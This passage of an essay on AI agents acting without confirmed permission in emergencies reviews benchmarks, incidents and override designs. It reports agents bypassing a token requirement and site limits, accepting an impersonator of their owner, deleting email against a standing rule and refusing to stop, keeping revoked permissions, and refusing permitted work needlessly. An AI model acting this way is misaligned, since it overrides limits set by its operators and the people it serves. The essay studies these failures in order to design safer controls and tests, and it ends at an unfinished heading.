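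| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 61.9% | 32.2% |

GPT 6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon have almost the same score but make opposite errors. In the forbidden versions, Neon never made a payment or any other prohibited change. Its only violations there were opening protected records too early, and it then refused the request. How much harm this does depends on the record, and disclosing a patient's file is harmful even if the agent does nothing else.

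Claude Opus 5.5 broke limits about as often as Neon but refused permitted work more than five times as often. So a model can avoid many needless refusals without breaking more limits, at least when the facts it needs are available.

Many agents failed because they didn't look up the facts that determined whether a request was allowed. In 66% of the failures on permitted requests, the agent never queried the record that would have shown it had permission. If it then refused, it treated unknown permission as denied permission when it could have found the answer. Of the 1,115 violations on forbidden requests, 78.3% were premature reads of protected records, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered enough evidence.

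In a second experiment, Zhao and Lin added a short checklist to the request, listing the policy and the conditions to confirm but not whether those conditions held. On 12 tasks with protected records, the four models' success rates rose from 30.6–86.1% to 97.2–100%. The models could apply the rules but often hadn't anticipated them. A checklist can't help in the same way if the flood has cut off the records the agent needs to check.

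The refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Zhao and Lin used trial runs to decide which of the 100 tasks to keep, and made later ones harder. They wrote and finalized another 24 tasks before running any of the tested models on them. GPT 6.2 Astra completed all the permitted work in those 24, compared with 66.8% in the harder set. The 31.8% is evidence that the model can refuse needlessly, but a company shouldn't expect that rate in its own work.

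The refusal count includes agents that deferred the decision. If an agent defers a clinic's insulin request and nobody is available to decide, the clinic gets no more than it would from a refusal. Outside an emergency, deferring may be sensible, as when an agent passes a doubtful payment to a colleague.

### Working around a missing token

AuthorizationBench and DeputyBench used simulated systems, but Claude has also worked around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

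Of these cases, the one in which Claude worked around a token requirement to reach data is the closest to an authorization problem, because a token is a credential. An agent that behaves this way could do more damage in an emergency, because more credentials will be missing and each task, such as helping a clinic, will seem more important and so a better reason to bypass access controls.

Anthropic described only examples, which don't show how often Claude behaves this way. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This change protects outside websites from the evaluations, but an agent running a relief warehouse can't do its job without connections to clinics and suppliers.

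### Obeying a stranger with the owner's name

An agent can also break the rules because it mistakenly believes it has permission. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks. The agents had their own email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, both older than the models in DeputyBench. Each agent had an owner, and twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

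One researcher copied the display name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the deception in their existing channel but accepted the researcher as its owner in a new private channel, probably because it had earlier messages to compare only in the first. Anyone can type a display name, so it can't serve as a credential.

Disasters make impersonation easier. When phones and networks fail, genuine staff write from borrowed phones and new accounts, so an unfamiliar channel is only weak evidence of fraud. But the agent may also lack the history in a new channel that could expose an impostor. For the warehouse agent, the clinic's name in a message would be almost no evidence that the clinic sent it, but calling back the clinic's registered number would still be useful.

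We can't work out a failure rate from *Agents of Chaos*, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one successful attempt to show each. The agents also resisted some attempts, including one at social engineering. Their tools were unrestricted, so almost nothing except the model's judgment could prevent a deceptive message from leading to a harmful action.

Shapira and colleagues also observed that the agents readily asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work on their own. An agent can therefore be hesitant about its task and still be too quick to trust whoever is giving the orders.

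### Forgetting a rule or keeping an old permission

In February 2026, an agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, without her approval. She was using the agent framework OpenClaw and, according to SmarterArticles, had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

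Yue's real inbox was much larger. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software condenses older material to make room. The approval rule apparently disappeared during this step. Yue told the agent to stop, but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is poor evidence of what was in its memory while it was deleting messages, because her question mentioned the rule. An operator investigating such a case would need the text that the model received before each deletion.

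The lost rule was the only approval check that SmarterArticles describes. If the mail program had required Yue to confirm each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, even after forgetting her instruction. Weeks of success on a smaller inbox would be a poor guide to how the agent handles a larger one, because a short test may never fill the model's memory. A warehouse agent faces the same problem in a flood, when it may read hundreds of messages after its manager states a limit.

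Agents can also carry on under a permission that has ended. *CoSec* (2026) tested 13 agent configurations in situations where permissions changed partway through, and sorted 795 of the resulting failures:

- In 29.9%, the agent continued earlier jobs or transactions, or relied on earlier memory, after the limits had changed.
- In 25.5%, it treated a wider permission as permission for everything.
- In 25.2%, it trusted restricted content because the source was familiar.
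- In 19.4%, it kept using a permission that someone had withdrawn.

These figures are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. The failures matter for emergency overrides because every override changes an agent's permissions twice, once when it starts and once when it ends. An agent allowed to send one-day supplies during a flood might take that as permission to send anything, or might keep sending the supplies after the identity server is back.

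### Tests without a real emergency

Agents may behave better in real use than in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares OpenAI researchers' observations of how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models had lower success rates in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the description was correct.

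If other benchmarks have the same gap, their failure rates overstate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The implications for a disaster are less clear, because an agent might mistake an urgent message from a clinic with no insulin and no working credentials for a test. It could then respond based on what it thinks is being tested.

The agent in the flooded warehouse may have no permitted way to send the insulin, nobody to ask, and no record that would settle what it is allowed to do. Neither AuthorizationBench nor DeputyBench recreates this situation. In AuthorizationBench, the agent always had a permitted way to finish the task and a user it could ask. In DeputyBench, only one of the 100 tasks depended on a required fact being unavailable.

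The scoring would also need to change. Suppose the agent sends a one-day supply of insulin without authorization and the clinic turns out to be genuine. AuthorizationBench would count this as exceeding authority if the task listed it as a forbidden action, however many patients it helped. An agent that refused would stay within its authority while the clinic ran out. DeputyBench penalizes needless refusals, but it counts refusing an expense claim and refusing to deliver insulin equally.

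The existing results still help in choosing an agent. An agent that opens protected records before checking the policy when every system is working is unlikely to become more careful when half of them are down, and one that refuses without looking for an available record probably won't call the clinic either. But we can't tell from these results whether a real emergency would make a given model more likely to overstep or to refuse.

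*Agents of Chaos* describes one case in which an agent took drastic action because the stakes seemed high. The agent was asked to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting the relevant email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

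## Rules for an agent that lacks permission in an emergency

An agent that can't confirm its permission in an emergency could leave the decision to people, take only actions that somebody approved beforehand, or use its own judgment. Published designs and developers' guidance now support each of these approaches. Limiting the agent to preapproved actions is the best basis for a rule, as long as people can still override its refusals. The agent can then use judgment to check a request, but not to decide how much power it has.

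### Only people may override

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a system for agents that manage cloud services. The agents hold no credentials for changing anything. An agent that wants to open a port in a firewall goes through these steps:

1. It proposes the exact change to an approval service, which checks the proposal against policy and signs a certificate for that change alone.
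2. It takes the certificate to the broker, a separate program that has the power to make changes.
3. The broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that the certificate is still valid and unused, and that the firewall hasn't changed too much since the approval.
4. The broker obtains a short-lived credential for the change, carries it out and signs a record of the result.

If the broker can't reach the service that tracks revoked certificates, it relies on its stored copy of that data for five seconds and then refuses all requests. In an emergency, a human operator can sign an override under a separate policy. The broker verifies the signature, makes the change only if that policy allows it, and sends an alert. Agents can't access the emergency credentials.

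This arrangement has a clear security advantage, because an attacker who deceives an agent can't gain emergency powers the agent doesn't have. He and Yu tested nine kinds of attack and fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and no unauthorized change got through. But the broker was supposed to refuse in every case, so the result doesn't show how often it would block an urgent, legitimate change.

Accountability is another reason to reserve overrides for people. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that organizations give staff discretion within a system of supervision, professional duties and penalties. A technician may have access to do something but hold back because it would be inappropriate. Shajari argues that organizations can't assume an agent will recognize exceptional circumstances and limit itself in the same way.

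The disadvantage is that people may be asleep, as the responsible officials were in Kerr County, or have too many requests to answer. He and Yu also acknowledge that a broker outage stops every agent from making any changes. Their human override also goes through the broker, so operators would need another route if the broker failed.

A disaster could also invalidate approvals that people gave earlier. At its strictest setting, the broker rejected a certified change if anything about the target was different from when it was approved, even its description. This stopped 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. The share would probably be higher in a flood, when stock levels and open roads change by the hour.

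### A few actions approved in advance

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a failure policy for robots that take their plans from a language model. For ordinary work, the robot fails closed, meaning it refuses the action if a signature is invalid, a field is missing or the permission checker has an error. It may then ask for clarification or a newly signed instruction.

A separate policy can allow a small set of emergency actions, each under narrow conditions. Chepuri and Srivastava's examples are stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A robot arm that is pressing someone against a wall could therefore let go without fresh approval, but it couldn't resume its task. They also rule out the dangerous shortcut of letting the robot carry out the model's plan unchecked when the checking program has crashed.

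These actions are mostly safe even if the emergency is false. An attacker who fakes an emergency may get the robot to stop, which can cause harm, but can't use it to carry off the medicine. The conditions for stopping still need care, because stopping isn't always safe. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and some got in the way of emergency crews. A robot that has stopped in front of a fire exit should move aside.

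In Shajari's design for agents in general, the responsible person or organization also sets a limit on an agent's authority in advance. That authority can shrink below the limit when conditions no longer match those in which the agent was evaluated, and can recover later. For example, during a severe market disruption, a trading agent might be allowed only to recommend orders instead of placing them itself. By this reasoning, an agent should have less freedom than usual during a flood, except to take actions planned for a flood.

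A prepared list contains only the actions somebody thought of in advance. None of the four robot actions, for example, would get insulin to a clinic. A relief warehouse would have to add delivery to its list, with limits as specific as those in Ohio's law on expired prescriptions.

### Judgment where instructions run out

Nobody can list every emergency, so there is a case for letting a capable agent decide when its instructions don't cover the situation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version of its guidance in October 2026, OpenAI argues that more capable models need good judgment for cases their instructions leave open, though they must still follow what people intend and accept oversight. An agent with good judgment might notice that a clinic's request is consistent with the clinic's usual order and the latest road closures, evidence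 that a simple rule would ignore.

Under the guidance quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model may point out overlooked consequences, but it should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". So although the warehouse manager would probably approve insulin for a clinic that had run out, the agent still doesn't have the manager's approval, however urgent the request.

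The Spec's list of risks includes manipulation by third parties, which covers false claims of authority. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The agent has permission to pay bills, but it needs to check any claim that the money should go to a different account. An agent should be just as cautious about a message that gives a new delivery address for medicine.

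The guidance is less direct about actions that the agent can't undo. When an action could have serious consequences or the request is unclear, the agent should state its assumption or ask. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This would help an agent that mistook a real disaster for an exercise. But OpenAI has moved the principle on controlling side effects to a level where users can override it, so a warehouse that wants a firm limit should build it into the dispatch software.

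Asking for permission helps only if someone can answer. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) told models to "default to inaction" when platform-level principles conflict. Inaction is a reasonable default for most office work, but if a clinic has no insulin, doing nothing can also be fatal.

Written guidance doesn't guarantee behavior either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and in its own tests, compliance was 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an older model. Those tests cover all kinds of behavior, so they don't show how a model would act in a flood. Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Spec's rules of action. Claude still got around a token requirement in one of Anthropic's published cases. An operator needs limits outside the model whichever kind of guidance the developer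 uses.

### A procedure for the agent

An agent should treat an emergency message as a claim to check. The message can move a request to the front of the queue and start the procedure below, but it gives the agent no new authority. Similarly, phone networks let callers they can't identify reach an emergency operator but not use the connection for anything else.

1. Identify what is missing and why. In DeputyBench, many agents refused permitted work without looking up the record that would have allowed it, so the agent should first query every source it may use. If it finds that someone has suspended the clinic, the refusal stands and the agent tells the person responsible. If the record is only unreachable, the agent continues.

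2. Verify the missing fact by another route. The agent can call the number that the clinic registered before the flood, or ask a manufacturer about a serial number. It must not use contact details from the message itself, since an impostor would supply those too.

3. Take any protective action that the list allows. At this stage, an action should be worth taking whether or not the request is genuine. The agent could reserve the stock, keep it refrigerated and alert staff. This is the warehouse equivalent of the robot's safe stop.

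4. Ask named people through two channels, with a deadline. The channels should be unlikely to fail together. A phone call and a radio message are better than email and chat over the same internet connection. The agent should say what it knows, what is missing and what it will do at the deadline. It can set the deadline by working backwards: if the last boat leaves at 4:00 p.m. and loading takes half an hour, it needs an answer by 3:30. Kerr County shows why the list should include deputies who are awake.

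5. If nobody answers, take the smallest reversible step already within scope. Silence isn't approval, so the permission for this step has to exist before the emergency. It also has to be small, because an impostor can choose to write at 3 a.m. or jam the phone line. If an irreversible step is the only useful one, the agent may take it only if the organization approved that exact step in advance.

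6. Log what happened, notify the people responsible, end the override and hand back control. The handover should list what it released, what is still on its way and which facts nobody has confirmed.

The agent can do some of these steps at the same time. For example, it should contact the manager while it is still trying the clinic's number, because waiting for one call to fail would use up time the manager may need.

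Ending the override also requires checking actions that are still queued. Shajari gives the example of an agent that places a trading order under one limit, which then falls while the order is still waiting. If the program that submits the order treats the earlier approval as final, the order goes through under a permission that no longer exists. A warehouse could make the same mistake with a delivery that the agent scheduled during the flood. The dispatch software should check the current permission just before the boat leaves, and an approval given for one flood should not carry over to the next.

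### Fixed limits

Four limits apply at every step, however convincing the emergency is.

The agent must not borrow or create credentials. If it uses the manager's password, its actions will be logged as the manager's, and an attacker who has deceived the agent will gain the manager's powers. Keeping such credentials out of the agent's reach, as He and Yu do, is safer than telling it not to use them.

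The agent must not invent metadata. An agent that types in a plausible lot number to get past a required field makes an unknown lot look safe to everyone who handles it later. If the form won't accept a blank, the agent should leave the item on hold and report the problem.

The agent must not switch off checks. Disabling a check removes its protection for every other request too, and staff may forget to turn it back on. An organization that wants a check to fail open can decide that beforehand, as Google promised to do for parts of its cloud service.

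An agent that lacks permission must not widen its own scope, including by getting another agent to do what it may not do itself. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec also tells models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

Software outside the model should enforce as many of these limits as possible. Agents sometimes exceed limits that are only stated in their instructions, and the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email seems to have lost the instruction.

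### The insulin request, run twice

Suppose the warehouse had a written rule for one kind of emergency delivery before the flood. If an official flood warning covers a clinic's district and the identity server is down, the agent may send the clinic a sealed box with one day's insulin. The box must come from a lot with complete records and go to the clinic's registered address. The driver may hand it over only if clinic staff confirm the request, and otherwise brings it back. Each clinic can get one box a day, and the warehouse can send at most ten in total.

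At 1:00 p.m. the agent receives a message, sent in a clinic's name, saying that the clinic has run out of insulin. The agent can't reach the identity server, but the morning's copy of the register lists the clinic as active. It calls the registered number, and nobody answers. It sets aside the lot without a provenance record and reserves the clinic's full order from another lot with complete records. It then tries to reach the manager and her deputy by phone and radio. By 3:30 neither has replied, so the agent puts a one-day box on the last boat.

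Up to this point, the agent does the same thing whether or not the sender is genuine, because it has the same information in both cases.

If the clinic is genuine, the driver finds a nurse who confirms the request and signs for the box. She also gives the driver a radio channel where the warehouse can reach her. The agent records the delivery and passes the new information to the manager, who can approve the rest of the order once back in contact. The patients have insulin for the night, but they lack the protection a full delivery would have given them if the boats stopped running the next day.

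If the sender is an impostor, they send a second message after the boat has left, saying that the clinic has moved to a school and asking the driver to go there. The agent treats this like changed bank details on a bill and doesn't redirect the boat, because the school isn't a registered address. Staff at the clinic say they never asked for insulin, so the driver takes the sealed box back. If a temperature log in the box shows that the insulin stayed cold, it can return to stock. The agent cancels the reservation and warns the manager that someone is using the clinic's name.

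The warehouse has lost a boat trip and kept some stock on hold for a few hours. That could still hurt another clinic if boats are scarce, so the limit on boxes also limits wasted trips. A bolder impostor might wait at the clinic in a nurse's uniform and steal a box, but that would be only one day's supply for one clinic unless the impostor could repeat the trick elsewhere.

### When the strict rule costs a life

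Suppose that the second message was true. Water entered the clinic, and the staff moved their patients to the school but could not take the registered phone. The driver finds an empty building and brings the insulin back, and a patient at the school dies. An agent that redirected the boat would have saved that patient.

Any limit strict enough to stop impostors will sometimes block a genuine request. It would be wrong to deny this or the harm the refusal can cause, and the organization that chose the limit shares responsibility for that harm.

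But the warehouse can't choose an agent that acts without permission only when the message is true. If the agent redirects the boat for this clinic, it will also redirect it for an impostor who sends the same words, and people will learn which words work. Other patients need the insulin lost that way. They may die a week later at another clinic without anyone connecting their deaths to the redirected boat. A fair comparison has to include them, although they are harder to identify than the patient at the school.

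This reply assumes that the agent cannot tell the two messages apart. If it had good evidence that the clinic had moved, such as an entry in the district's official evacuation list, ignoring that evidence would be hard to defend. The warehouse could have allowed for this by accepting any address on that list. The objection is therefore more a reason to prepare a better scope than to let the agent exceed the one it has.

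The strict rule does worst in the remaining cases, where nobody foresaw the problem, nobody can be reached, and the forbidden action would do little harm if the request were false. A person on the spot may still be able to act. The driver could go on to the school, see the patients and call for a decision by radio, or hand over the box and take responsibility afterwards. Warehouses should let people do this, and drivers should know that they can. If no person is there, someone may die because the agent followed the rule.

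Accepting that drawback is reasonable while agents still exceed their permissions in tests and anyone can send them a convincing false story. The case for a wider scope would be stronger if an agent proved reliable at telling real emergencies from false ones. Even then, people should widen the scope between emergencies, because an agent that decides during a flood that it can be trusted with more is relying on judgment that nobody has confirmed.

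### Who prepares the scope and answers for its gaps

The organization that runs the agent has to prepare the scope. In the warehouse, a pharmacist should decide which medicines may leave without the usual approval and in what quantity, even though the manager knows the stock and the boats. Clinics should register a backup phone number and the place they would move to in a flood. One named person should sign the scope, and a deputy should be able to change it during an emergency.

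Software can't check whether the scope is sensible. If the warehouse never listed evacuation sites, the agent will follow the rule correctly and the patients at the school will go without insulin. He and Yu make a similar point about their broker. It can confirm that a change matches its certificate, but it will carry out a harmful change if the approval service certified it.

The organization should be accountable for that gap, just as it would be if it had released insulin to a thief. The signer should explain why the scope left out a foreseeable need, and the organization should correct the scope before the next flood. If the agent broke a clear limit, the developer and whoever configured the software have to explain how it could. A person who overrides the agent is accountable for that decision, but the review should consider what they could have known at the time. Otherwise the driver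 outside the empty clinic may take the box back because that seems safest for himself.

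## How to test emergency rules without creating a way in

The flooded warehouse has a written rule that lets its agent send a one-day box of insulin while the identity server is down. Before relying on the rule, the managers need to know how often the agent turns away a genuine clinic and how often it supplies an impostor. To find out, they have to cut connections, remove data and simulate emergencies. A careless test can itself cause harm. In Ontario in 2020, an employee who meant to practice on an alert system sent the public a false alert about a nuclear plant.

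### Matched cases

The test set has to vary two things separately. The emergency is either real or false, and the authorization metadata is complete, innocently missing or removed on purpose. That gives six kinds of case:

| Metadata | Real emergency | False emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A registered clinic has run out of insulin | A registered clinic invents a shortage to be served first |
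| Innocently missing | The flood has cut off the clinic's identity record | An impostor writes while the identity server happens to be down |
| Removed on purpose | A suspended clinic hides its suspension, but its patients do need insulin | A thief cuts the server's connection and then asks for insulin |

The managers should write down the right response to each case before running any. In the case of the suspended clinic, the agent should refuse and alert the person responsible, who can decide how to help the patients.

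An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks, as does one that grants everything on a test made up only of real emergencies. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with matched pairs like DeputyBench's, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. It has 135 pairs of office tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in only one field, such as whether the system has verified who wrote a memo.

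With the field hidden, the two versions in each pair looked identical, so models could pass only by chance. Ten models from early 2026 passed 5.8% of the pairs on average. When the researchers showed the models who wrote each document and what the user was allowed to do, the average rose to 49%. A simulated check that blocked every unauthorized action raised the average only to 63%, because the models still failed to carry out many authorized actions.

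The 5.8% is also a warning to test writers that the two versions of a case must differ in something the agent can find out. In the insulin example, the genuine clinic and the impostor sent the same first message, and the agent rightly treated them alike. If a test required release for one and refusal for the other, an agent could pass only by luck. When the agent can't tell the two versions apart, the right answer is the same limited step in both, and the testers record separately how much harm remains.

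Emergency requests also tend to look suspicious even when they are genuine. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varied how risky a task looked separately from whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. A genuine urgent message from an unknown number with half its fields blank belongs in the second group, so a good score on the first group would be a poor guide to how the clinic will fare.

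Changing several things at once makes it hard to tell which one caused the result. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), unauthorized actions in finance tasks rose from 18.0% to 23.9% under pressure. But the pressured version added urgency, higher stakes and a directive about an alternative action, so the rise can't be attributed to urgency alone.

### What to measure

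Five measures cover most of what can go wrong.

- **Wrongful refusals** include urgent, legitimate requests that the agent leaves undecided past the deadline.
- **Wrongful overrides** can happen on genuine requests too, for instance if the agent sends a month's insulin when the rule allows a day's. *TACT-Bench* (2026) counts such cases. Three open-weight models used a forbidden tool on 4.35% to 6.76% of legitimate requests, while three commercial models never did.
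- **Time to a safe action** runs from the request to the first step that protects the patients, such as the boat leaving or a person taking over the decision. Runs that never reach such a step count as late. Leaving them out would make an agent that gives up on hard cases look fast.
- **Access left open** means overrides that still work after the emergency has ended.
- **Log completeness** is the share of runs in which a reviewer could reconstruct what was missing, what the agent did about it, what left the warehouse and when the override ended.

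Here are invented results for 200 pairs, each with one genuine and one false request:

| Measure | Always refuses | Always grants | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals, of 200 | 200 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Wrongful overrides, of 200 | 0 | 200 | 9 | 2 |
| Pairs right on both versions | 0 | 0 | 179 | 168 |
| Median time to a safe action | Never | 1 minute | 14 minutes | 35 minutes |
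| Overrides still open an hour after the end | 0 | 400 | 6 | 0 |
| Complete logs, of 400 | 400 | 400 | 388 | 400 |

Agent A gets more pairs right than Agent B. It makes 18 fewer wrongful refusals but 7 more wrongful overrides, so on this test set B does less harm if a wrongful override is more than about 2.6 times (18 ÷ 7) as bad as a wrongful refusal.

Half the requests in the test set are false, but the share may be different in the warehouse's actual mail. If 90% of the requests the warehouse receives are genuine, A's advantage on wrongful refusals counts nine times as heavily as B's advantage on wrongful overrides. B then does less harm only if a wrongful override is more than about 23 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

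A's six open overrides are a different problem, because software can close an override on time whatever the model does. The warehouse should add that software before it compares the agents.

### Breaking the connections

A test of missing data has to make the data go missing in realistic ways. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting the two.) For each call the agent makes, the program does the following:

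1. It reads which tool the agent is calling and with what input.
2. It decides whether to cause a fault, using a schedule that testers can repeat.
3. It passes the call on unchanged, delays it, never answers, returns an error or alters the answer.
4. It records what it did.

A fault can be permanent, happen once, or come and go. The mix of faults came from problem reports in 1,774 public software projects. The researchers ran each task with and without faults so they could attribute any difference in scores to the faults. Task scores fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models they tested lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

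No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs meant to have faults, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs increased the drop from 60% to 67%. The warehouse should likewise check that the agent tried to contact the identity server, or it may conclude that the agent handled an outage it never encountered.

These faults were accidental. The warehouse would also have to test deliberate ones, such as an attacker cutting the connection to the suspension list just before a suspended clinic writes.

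*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) gives a useful standard for passing such a test. The system must detect the fault, take a suitable countermeasure and still produce a final answer within its rules. An agent that sends the right box without noticing that the register is a week old would fail the first requirement.

The testers should also switch off a safeguard in the test copy to see whether the results get worse. *ADF-EA* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' requests to devices and fetches fresh evidence when the old evidence is out of date. Without the fetching step, the system no longer recovered in any of the 14 cases where it had recovered from outdated evidence. If switching off a safeguard doesn't change the results, either the safeguard has no effect or the test can't detect its effect.

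The approval channel needs to be tested in the same way, because people are part of the system. The testers can send requests faster than the manager and deputies can answer them, with one urgent request among them, and raise the rate until the urgent request misses its deadline. They should also test what happens when an approver never answers, answers after the boat has left, or approves an order that the agent has since changed.

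### Proving that an override stays within its limits

Tests cover only the sequences of events that somebody tried, but a formal proof can cover every possible sequence if the limit is precise enough to write as mathematics.

Suppose the dispatch software counts the boxes it has sent under the override, *s*, and releases another only if *s* < 10 and the time *t* is before the expiry time *T*. We can prove by induction that *s* never exceeds 10 and that no box leaves at or after *T*. Both conditions hold at the start, when *s* is 0 and nothing has left. If they hold before a step, they also hold after it, because the software sends a box only when *s* is at most 9 and *t* is before *T*. They therefore hold after any number of steps, whatever messages the agent receives.

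The proof is only as reliable as its description of the software. If two copies of the program both read *s* = 9 and each sends a box, eleven boxes leave. A proof can treat reading and updating the count as one step only if the real software prevents other programs from acting between the two. An attacker who can set the clock back can also keep the override active past its time limit. The proof must cover every way stock can leave, including through a second agent acting for the first.

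No proof of this kind can establish that ten boxes is a sensible number or that there is a flood.

### Drills

Drills with staff reveal problems that fault tests and proofs miss, such as a radio that nobody knows how to use. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends that staff talk through the manual procedure every quarter and carry it out twice a year, away from the production system. The instructions must be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the failed system, with offline copies. AWS also advises setting the trigger beforehand, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that nobody has to debate whether to take over.

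A drill is easier to learn from if it answers one question. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) suggests testing whether the lawful authority can cancel every emergency allocation of computing power while an identity provider is down and the agents disagree. A drill at the warehouse could test whether the manager can end the override while the identity server is still down.

Testers can also use records of past emergencies. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), on agents that analyze satellite images for crisis response, proposes replaying archived requests with the images available at the time and comparing the agent's maps with those the analysts delivered. This puts nobody at risk, but the archive shows only how people handled the requests they received. It won't include a clinic that couldn't send a message during a flood.

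### The runtime assurance study

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested how a system should combine its checks. Under his "runtime assurance contract", an agent may act only if every mandatory check passes. A check that fails or can't finish blocks the action, whatever the other results. The study compared this rule with a weighted risk score and with a simple check of the declared file path and the format of the change.

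The actions were file changes proposed by a coding agent. Zabolotnii used 174 constructed cases: 87 with a planted violation, such as a hidden password or a path leading outside the permitted folders, and 87 harmless controls of matching kinds. The right response was to block 63 of the violations and send the other 24 to a human reviewer. The first run exposed seven gaps in the detectors, which Zabolotnii then fixed.

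| Rule | Let through, of 63 to block | Let through, of 24 for review | Harmless changes refused, of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass, first run | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Every check must pass, after the fix | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted score, published example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Simple path and format check | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The weighted score did badly because of its settings. The three risk signals had weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system refused an action only when their total reached 0.6, so no single violation was enough. When Zabolotnii lowered the threshold to the smallest weight or below, any one violation led to a refusal, and the score made the same decisions as the strict rule in every case. He proved that the two match for yes-or-no signals under a few stated conditions.

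In a harder test, a model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the detectors or the earlier cases. The strict rule let through 35 of the 79 violations. Some of these came from flaws in the test setup, involved obvious dummy passwords, or were faults the detectors were never meant to catch. That left 16 missed violations out of the 62 that the detectors should have caught, or 26%. The tuned score let through the same cases, because combining checks differently cannot make up for a missing detector.

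The test closest to an emergency override used 18 short scripted sequences in which approvals went out of date or reviewers became unavailable. The full contract gave the intended result in all 18. A version that accepted old approvals after the situation had changed got 13 right, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected results, so the test confirms that the software follows the policy but not that the policy is right. In another trial with 72 attempted actions, the contract made no errors, but neither did a separately written system with the same features.

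These results all come from one narrow domain with artificial cases, and the code behind the main comparison is private. Zabolotnii did not measure the practical effects of refusals. A programmer whose harmless change is refused can usually try again in an hour, but two wrongful refusals in 87 would be much more serious if they were insulin orders.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent makes no wrongful override in *n* trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

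(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the warehouse needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure it needs about 4,750 trials in total, and with two it needs about 6,300. It has to set the number of trials beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get good results.

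Small tests therefore leave error rates uncertain. ADF-EA wrongly rejected none of 86 legal requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Agent B made two wrongful overrides in 200, an observed rate of 1% with an upper bound of about 3%.

The trials also have to resemble the requests the agent will receive, and they must not be copies of each other. If the warehouse runs 30 scenarios 100 times each and the agent always responds the same way to a given scenario, it has 30 independent trials, not 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. An earlier version of Zabolotnii's study reported 280 cases, until a review found that most were near-copies. In the rebuilt set, none of 87 violations got through after the fix. If those were random trials, that result would suggest a rate below 3.5%, but the rate on the independently written cases was 26%.

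The arithmetic treats each request as a random draw, which doesn't hold for an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker reads each refusal, changes the message and tries again, then reuses whatever works. Even an attacker who only guessed at random would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 tries if one message in 1,000 got through.

For attacks, testers should report who attacked, how long the attackers had, what they knew about the rule and the worst thing they achieved, rather than a failure rate. The limit of ten boxes matters more here than any percentage because it still holds after an attacker finds a message that works.

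### When the test is the way in

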